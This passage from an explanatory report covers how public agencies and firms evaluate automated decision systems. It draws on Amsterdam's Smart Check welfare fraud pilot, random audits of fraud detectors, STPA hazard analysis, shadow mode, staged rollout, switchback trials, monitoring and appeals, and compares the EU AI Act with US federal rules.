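| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
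|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The increase was probably because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it could easily have prevented the increase.

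The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants or the investigators' judgements may have changed, and the city admitted that its labels were partly subjective. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but chance may also have contributed to that gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The pilot was probably too small to measure some of these differences well, but it also gave the city no good evidence that the model was fair.

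The comparison with caseworkers was also weak. The joint investigation says people reviewed the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports' technical account says the model fully replaced the initial screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. Asking caseworkers to assess a random half of the applications would have allowed a fair comparison.

In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, although the project manager had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased too.

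The pilot served its purpose by revealing problems that earlier tests had missed, before wider use of the model, but some applicants faced unnecessary investigations during it. The public record also remains confusing, because the Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally.

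Many public bodies know less about their systems than Amsterdam did. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 national organisations with 433 AI systems and found that the government did not know whether many of the systems worked as intended. The organisations said they had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of the systems.

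### What detection is worth

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful. In the bank example, an investigator finds one fraud in every 1,000 payments by checking at random, and about 83 in every 1,000 by checking alarms. Suppose a check costs 10 dollars and stopping a fraud saves 500. Checking all 10,890 alarms costs about 109,000 dollars and saves 450,000. After the number of frauds halves, checking the alarms costs about 104,000 dollars but saves only 225,000. If the bank blocked every flagged payment without a check, it would save the investigators' time but refuse almost 10,000 honest payments.

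There is some evidence of such benefits in practice. HMRC estimated that it saved 60 million pounds in its first rollout, despite the harm to eligible families. *FraudFox* reports a visible fall in fraud losses after a live fraud prevention system began using it. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a general decline in fraud could explain part of the fall. A company could measure the benefit more reliably by using the new detector for a random half of its payments and comparing the losses in the two halves.

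Detecting card fraud is a better use of machine learning than investigating welfare cases. A bank makes millions of decisions and can usually apologise for a wrongly refused payment, while a city has fewer cases to learn from and a single mistake can do much more harm.

### Random audits

Random audits can fix much of the labelling problem. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a control group as a simple way to learn about cases that a detector would otherwise block. Our bank could let through a random 1% of the payments it would normally block, or about 109 payments. Nine of them would be fraudulent and would cost the bank 4,500 dollars. From the results, the bank could estimate that its precision was probably between 4% and 15%. After ten such rounds, it could narrow the range to between about 7% and 10%.

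It takes more work to measure how many frauds the detector misses. In the example, 100 of the nearly 990,000 approved payments are fraudulent, so investigators checking at random would have to check about 10,000 on average to find one. They can save effort by checking suspicious payments more often, provided that every payment has some known chance of selection. If each payment in a group has a 1% chance of being checked, each fraud they find there counts as 100 in the estimate.

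*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* recommends a similar compromise for insurers. They would choose claims to investigate with a probability proportional to each claim's score, instead of always choosing the claim with the highest score. A claim with a 30% predicted chance of fraud would be three times as likely to be investigated as one with a 10% chance. Insurers would still focus on suspicious claims but would sometimes learn about others.

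Even random audits only cover past payments. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that nobody can use such data to guarantee a detector's current error rate without an assumption about how fast fraud changes. For example, two banks could have identical records up to today, but the payments that the detector approves today could all be honest at one bank and all be fraudulent at the other. No calculation could distinguish the two banks until today's labels arrive.

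Deng therefore asks the bank to state in advance how much the risk could have risen since the audits. Suppose the bank allows automatic approval only if fewer than 0.5% of approved payments are fraudulent. It audits 1,000 of them at random and finds no fraud, so by the rule of three the upper limit on the fraud rate is 0.3%. If the audits are ten days old on average, and the bank assumes that the fraud rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, the limit becomes 0.4%, and automatic approval can continue. If they are 30 days old on average, the limit is 0.6%, and staff should review the payments instead. Deng's actual method is stricter, because it accounts for many thresholds and dates.

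Audits take up some of the time that automation is supposed to save. Deng simulated them on three sets of financial data. With the risk assumed constant, the method automated 67% to 84% of decisions, but people still had to review 24% to 46% of cases, including the audits. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many increased the total workload. A bank that expects fraudsters to adapt would also have to allow for some change in the risk, which would reduce automation further.

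A tax evader can't lower his chance of a random audit by making his return look safe, an advantage that a better model can't provide. Random audits can also reveal tricks that are missing from the model's training data. If one return in 1,000 uses such a trick, 3,000 random audits have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those returns, though the auditor still has to recognise the trick.

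Most people who face a random audit are honest, so the burden on them matters. A bank can check a payment with a short phone call, but a full tax audit can take days, and a welfare investigation may involve a home visit. An agency could begin by briefly checking a random sample of people, for example by asking each for one payslip, and investigate further only if the answer raises doubts.

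## Evaluation before, during and after deployment

Random audits can measure a detector only once it is in use. An agency also needs to find dangerous interactions before release, limit the harm from those it missed, and notice when the system changes, and no single method does all of this.

Most of the examples below concern an invented agency that pays housing benefit. Its software searches address records for families who seem to have moved away and suspends their payments. If no caseworker confirms a suspended claim within 30 days, the software closes it.

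### Hazard analysis

Engineers can use Nancy Leveson's four-step method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for unsafe interactions before any software exists, because they do the analysis on paper.

1. **Define losses and hazards.** The agency lists the outcomes it wants to avoid, such as a family losing its home, and the hazards that can lead to them, such as an eligible family having no benefit when the rent is due.
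2. **Draw the control structure.** A diagram shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. The software tells the payment system to suspend or resume payments. Caseworkers can overrule the software, and they learn about families from letters and calls. Managers decide how many caseworkers to employ, but they see only monthly totals.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The analysts consider four ways in which each command could cause a hazard. The table does this for "suspend".
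4. **Find the causes.** The analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about, including when every component works as designed.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The software keeps paying a family that has moved away |
| Given when it should not be | The software suspends an eligible family |
| Too early or too late | The software suspends a family before it has had time to reply |
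| Ended too soon or continued too long | The suspension continues after the family has proved that it is eligible |

A long queue is one possible cause of the outcome in the last row. A family sends in its tenancy agreement on the first day, and the document system puts it in the caseworkers' queue. If the wait is longer than 30 days, the software closes the claim before anyone has read the agreement, even though the document system, the software and the caseworkers have all followed their instructions. The agency can prevent this by stopping the 30-day clock when a reply arrives, and can test the change by sending in replies while the queue is long.

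The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson co-wrote, reports that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that those methods found and many more, often involving software. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and only STPA found the cause. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's developers, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents. STPA also gives no probabilities, so the agency still has to decide which scenarios to deal with first.

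In *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, Judge, Elahi and colleagues point out that established methods for managing risk work only on uncertainties that someone can see or imagine. This applies to STPA too. But in many of the disasters they studied, someone had knowledge that the decision-makers lacked or didn't act on. They therefore recommend involving people without technical expertise. For example, a receptionist at the agency may know that the queue passes 30 days every January. Because Judge and colleagues studied failures, their cases can't show how often such warnings are wrong.

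An analysis also goes out of date. In August 2019 a lightning strike in England led to a power cut that affected over a million users and disrupted railways, hospitals and airports. Many small generators had joined the grid over the previous decade, and according to Judge and colleagues, these may together have lost more output than the two large power stations that shut down. The agency should therefore repeat its analysis whenever it changes the software, the data or the staffing.

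### Simulation and drills

STPA can identify a long queue as dangerous, but a simulation is better for estimating when the queue will get that long. Suppose caseworkers can process 1,000 replies a week and the suspensions produce 1,200. The backlog grows by 200 a week, so after about five months a new reply waits more than 30 days. A three-month pilot would end before the software closed any claims because of this delay.

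The result depends on what the modellers assume about people. Families who hear nothing may phone the agency, which leaves caseworkers less time for the replies. If the calls reduce their capacity to 900 replies a week, the wait reaches 30 days after only three months.

Modellers usually validate a simulation by fitting it to one period and checking its predictions for another. If the queue was short in both periods, a simulation with the extra calls and one without them will fit equally well. The modellers need to test both on a busy period, such as the weeks after an earlier change in the rules, and compare calls and complaints as well as queue length. But the old records contain no responses to automatic suspensions, so they also have to check their predictions in the first weeks of real use.

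Drills provide evidence about common-cause failures. The agency could send a month's worth of invented replies in one day, disconnect the document server, or load an address file in which every date is wrong. Engineers at Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when staff are available to fix whatever breaks. A benefits agency should run its drills on a copy of its system, because a missed rent payment does much more harm than an interrupted film. Drills provide little evidence about failures nobody thought to stage, and staff who expect a drill may respond faster than on an ordinary day.

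### Running the system without letting it act

In shadow mode, as in the shadow trial for air traffic control, nobody acts on the software's output. Shadow mode is a good way to measure errors from overlapping data or out-of-date records. If the software flags 1,000 families in a month, caseworkers can phone a random 300 of them. If 180 turn out to be eligible, the agency knows that between about 54% and 66% of the flags are wrong, and no family has lost any money. The agency can also compare the number of flags with the number its caseworkers could handle.

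Shadow mode can't show how families respond to a suspension, because no suspensions happen. It can also give misleading results if caseworkers see the flags and treat the flagged families differently.

### Staged expansion

The agency can then let the software act on a small number of claims and expand in stages. *Beyond Model Readiness* distinguishes between shortcomings that should block a release, those that should limit its scope, and those the agency only needs to monitor. For example, unlawful data sharing would block the release, while a shortage of trained staff might limit it to a small pilot.

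Before each stage, the agency should write down what would make it stop. One rule might be to pause if more than 5% of suspensions turn out to be wrong or if any reply waits more than ten days. Managers who have already promised savings will find it harder to explain away a bad result if they agreed to the rule beforehand. The rule must also specify which cases count. In the British child benefit scheme, the early results were misleading because eligible parents replied first. The agency could apply the error limit only to suspensions at least 60 days old and apply the waiting-time limit immediately.

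Frequent checks cause false alarms. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of pausing a system that is working well, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause in 20 weeks is 64%. The agency can require stronger evidence before pausing the system, which delays the detection of real problems, or accept some unnecessary pauses. When a mistake could cause a family to lose its home, accepting the pauses seems better.

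Staged expansion limits the harm from effects that appear only at scale, but it can't reveal them before the agency reaches that scale. If caseworkers become overloaded at 3,000 suspensions a month, a stage with 500 won't overload them. An agency that then jumps to 5,000 exceeds the limit by 2,000. One that doubles the number each time goes from 500 to 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and exceeds it by only 1,000. But doubling takes longer, and in the meantime the agency keeps paying people who have moved away.

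### Trials of whole areas and switchbacks

A stage may also mislead the agency about benefits. Suppose families normally wait 20 days for a decision, and the agency introduces a second program that prepares claims for caseworkers. If the program prepared every claim, the average wait would fall to 18 days. The agency first tries it on a random half of the claims in each office. Caseworkers deal with the prepared claims first because they are easier, so the other claims wait longer.

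| | Prepared claims | Other claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program off | – | 20 days | 20 days |
| Random half of claims in each office | 9 days | 29 days | 19 days |
| Program used for all claims | 18 days | – | 18 days |

The trial suggests that the program saves 20 days, but it would save only two. Randomising whole offices would remove this bias, because the two kinds of claim would no longer share caseworkers.

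The drawback is that the agency needs many offices. If average waits vary between offices with a standard deviation of about four days for reasons unrelated to the program, the agency would need about 63 offices with the program and 63 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-day difference. Including more claims from each office would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from differences between offices.

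In a switchback trial, the agency turns the program on and off in the same office and compares the periods. This cancels out permanent differences between offices, so the agency needs fewer offices for the trial. Taxi and delivery companies use switchbacks because a new price affects drivers and customers throughout a city within minutes.

A benefits queue responds more slowly. Suppose that after each switch, the average wait moves halfway towards its new long-term level every week. If the agency switches every week, the waits alternate between 18.7 and 19.3 days, and the program appears to save only 0.7 days. If it switches every four weeks and ignores the first two weeks of each period, it estimates a saving of about 1.6 days, much closer to the truth. But it discards half its data and can fit only 13 periods into a year. It should also randomise the order of the periods, so that the program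 isn't always on when a regular event, such as a payday, affects the queue.

Neither design captures slow or national effects well. Fraudsters may need a year to learn how a program works, and claimants in different areas can share advice online.

### Monitoring outcomes

Once the system is in general use, the agency should monitor what happens to families as well as the software's accuracy. Suppose the software suspends payments to 1,000 families a month and 10% of the suspensions are wrong. If caseworkers restore payments after five days, those 100 families go without benefits for a combined 500 days. If a backlog increases the delay to 30 days, the total rises to 3,000 days, even though the software is as accurate as before.

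Useful measures therefore include the time until suspended payments resume and the share of affected families who fall behind on rent. The agency has to ask some families directly, because families who give up leave no complaint in the records.

The sample has to be large enough to reveal a change. Suppose staff check a random sample of suspensions every week and raise the alarm if the sample's error rate is three standard errors above the usual 10%. With 100 checks, the threshold is 19%. If the true error rate rises to 15%, the chance of an alarm in any week is only about one in eight. With 400 checks, the threshold is 14.5%, and an alarm in the first week is more likely than not.

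Incident reports can reveal failures that no measure covers, including near misses. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976, and people who report their own unintentional mistakes have some protection from penalties. Without such protection, a caseworker who closes the wrong claim may not report it. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it also rises when staff become more willing to report.

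Reports are especially important when AI agents from different organisations interact, since each organisation sees only part of what happened. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the first, the organisation can shut down the whole system, but in the last, each organisation can only withdraw its own agents and warn others.

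### Appeals and reversibility

Appeals provide data on wrong decisions, but not a representative sample. If 100 families in a city and 100 in a rural area wrongly lose their benefit, and 40 of the city families but only 10 of the rural families appeal successfully, the software will appear to have made four times as many mistakes in the city.

The reasons appeals succeed are more useful than the number that succeed. If 30 of the 50 families had separated parents who shared custody, the agency probably has a faulty rule. It should then find every suspended family in that situation and restore their payments, including those who never appealed, a step Robodebt lacked.

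To undo a decision, the agency has to record which data and which version of the software produced it. It also needs a way to work without the software. When Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check pilot, it could return to its caseworkers because it still employed them. An agency that dismisses its caseworkers after a successful first year may no longer be able to switch the software off.

Switching off the software also doesn't reverse what it did. If 3,000 families' payments are suspended when engineers stop it, those families may remain unpaid until someone restarts the payments. The designers should decide in advance whether payments resume automatically, and then practise the procedure. Some harm will remain, since a late payment won't get a family its old flat back. The harder a decision is to reverse, the stronger the case for checking it before anyone acts on it.

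### Designs that are easier to control

Engineers can also rely less on prediction, for example by keeping spare capacity. In a standard model with one caseworker, random arrivals and random processing times, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average processing time, where ρ is the share of her time that she is busy. If each case takes an hour on average, the average wait is four hours when she is busy 80% of the time, nine hours at 90% and 19 hours at 95%. An office can make the wait much shorter by leaving a fifth of her time free, but it has to pay for that time.

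The agency can also loosen the coupling by giving families a month to reply before it stops any money, as HM Revenue & Customs now does. If 400 flagged families really have moved away and each receives 600 pounds a month, the delay costs up to 240,000 pounds for each monthly group, but it protects the flagged families who are still eligible. The agency can use shadow mode to estimate how many flagged families have moved away and how many are still eligible.

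An automatic stop limits the harm from a sudden failure. If the software normally suspends payments to 50 families a day, engineers can make it stop at 150 and alert a caseworker. If a faulty address file then marks 5,000 families as having moved, only 150 lose their payments. It will also stop the software when many people really have moved, for instance after a factory closes, and it won't catch a fault that adds only 20 wrong suspensions a day.

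Local adaptation helps when places differ or change quickly. An office near an open land border could require stronger evidence before suspending anyone, because travel records there are less complete. But families in the same circumstances might then get different decisions from different offices, and testers would have more versions to examine. Local changes can also move a problem elsewhere, such as when one office speeds up by passing its difficult cases to another.

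### Early action under uncertainty

When tests leave much uncertain, regulators have to decide how much evidence to wait for. Kolt and colleagues propose three principles based on complexity theory:

- **Early and scalable intervention.** Regulators should be able to act before harm spreads. If a system makes too many decisions for people to check, they may need automated oversight despite its flaws.
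- **Adaptive governance.** Rules should change as regulators learn more. Broad standards can work better than detailed rules that try to anticipate every case.
- **Suitable risk thresholds.** Regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening safety standards after the interim results of a test.

Kolt and colleagues defend precaution against the common objection that it sacrifices a technology's benefits to avoid harms that may never occur. They argue that the losses from delayed action can multiply, while the losses from early action often only add up. If a fault affects 10 offices and the number doubles every week, 320 offices have it after five weeks. If it spreads to 10 more offices each week, 60 have it. This argument is convincing where harm multiplies, as it might through a shared software update, but weaker for a system whose errors rise in proportion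 to the number of claims. The benefits of a system can also grow over time, so early restrictions may sacrifice more than Kolt and colleagues suggest.

People can misuse a system's complexity to excuse a failure or to oppose a release. After a failure, an operator may claim that nobody could have foreseen it. That claim isn't always credible, since Robodebt's main faults were foreseeable. Before a release, an opponent may argue that the system must stay out of use because nobody can prove it safe, but that standard would also rule out software that reads addresses in a post office.

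Kolt and colleagues partly avoid both extremes by treating the level of interconnection as central, so that a closed system needs less caution than one connected to critical infrastructure. They leave the thresholds to future research. Until those exist, regulators can at least ask anyone who cites complexity to describe how the harm would spread, how quickly, and whether anyone could stop or reverse it.

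### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in the Act's *Annex III*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose rather than measured error rates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples from all three fields.

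| Field | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without directly changing anything |
| Public benefits | Assessing eligibility, or flagging applications for a fraud check | Translating an application |
| Finance | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Detecting forged documents in a loan application |

The Commission's guidelines are not binding. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but national authorities are likely to follow the Commission's.

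A learned policy that controls traffic signals could be high-risk under the EU AI Act, while Google's Green Light, which only makes recommendations to engineers, probably would not be. The Commission would also limit the high-risk category to operators that a member state has identified as critical. A July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems that serve only to optimise performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A supplier might argue that its software only shortens queues because a separate circuit prevents crossing streams of traffic from getting green lights at the same time. But a traffic jam can delay an ambulance, a danger that the Commission mentions in its draft. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle rules, and most of the Act's duties do not apply to them directly.

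The European Commission treats fraud flags on benefit applications as high-risk even if a caseworker makes the decision, because a flag can lead to delay or suspension. So the EU's AI Act would cover a system like Smart Check. It probably would not cover Robodebt or the British child benefit scheme, even if they had operated in the EU, because it does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people. An agency could cause the same harm with such software without having any duties under the Act.

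The Act exempts financial fraud detection from the credit scoring category. Under the draft guidelines, this applies even if a lender also uses the result to assess an applicant's credit, as long as detecting fraud is the main purpose. The exemption makes some sense, since a bank can often correct a mistaken fraud alarm with a phone call. But people who commit fraud adapt to the systems that detect it, so these systems need monitoring more than most. Detecting tax evasion is not on the list of high-risk uses either, and a recital of the Act separates tax authorities' administrative proceedings from law enforcement. A model like the one in Mexico would therefore probably not be high-risk.

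Some critics doubt that lists of this kind can work. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that companies will rearrange their systems to avoid regulated categories. The Commission's draft addresses one version of this problem by treating linked AI systems, including groups of agents, as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. Paz's empirical work is about students who drop out of university, so it provides little evidence about how companies will respond to the Act.

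Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. Where relevant, the monitoring must cover interactions with other AI systems. Such monitoring goes beyond testing components, but a provider may not see a benefits office's queue unless the office shares its data. The office must also monitor the system and inform the provider about risks.

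The EU postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out both new dates. The reasons given in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. Agencies that want the Annex III protections will have to adopt them voluntarily for 16 months longer than planned.

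### What US federal rules require

In the United States, the main federal rules on "high-impact" AI come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements.

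Because the definition depends on the effect of a decision, it can cover a federal fraud model as well as a benefits model. But the memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it does not govern a city's traffic lights, a bank's fraud detector or Waymo's taxis, which have to follow other federal and state rules. The memorandum is also easier to change than a law. Kolt and colleagues note that President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025.
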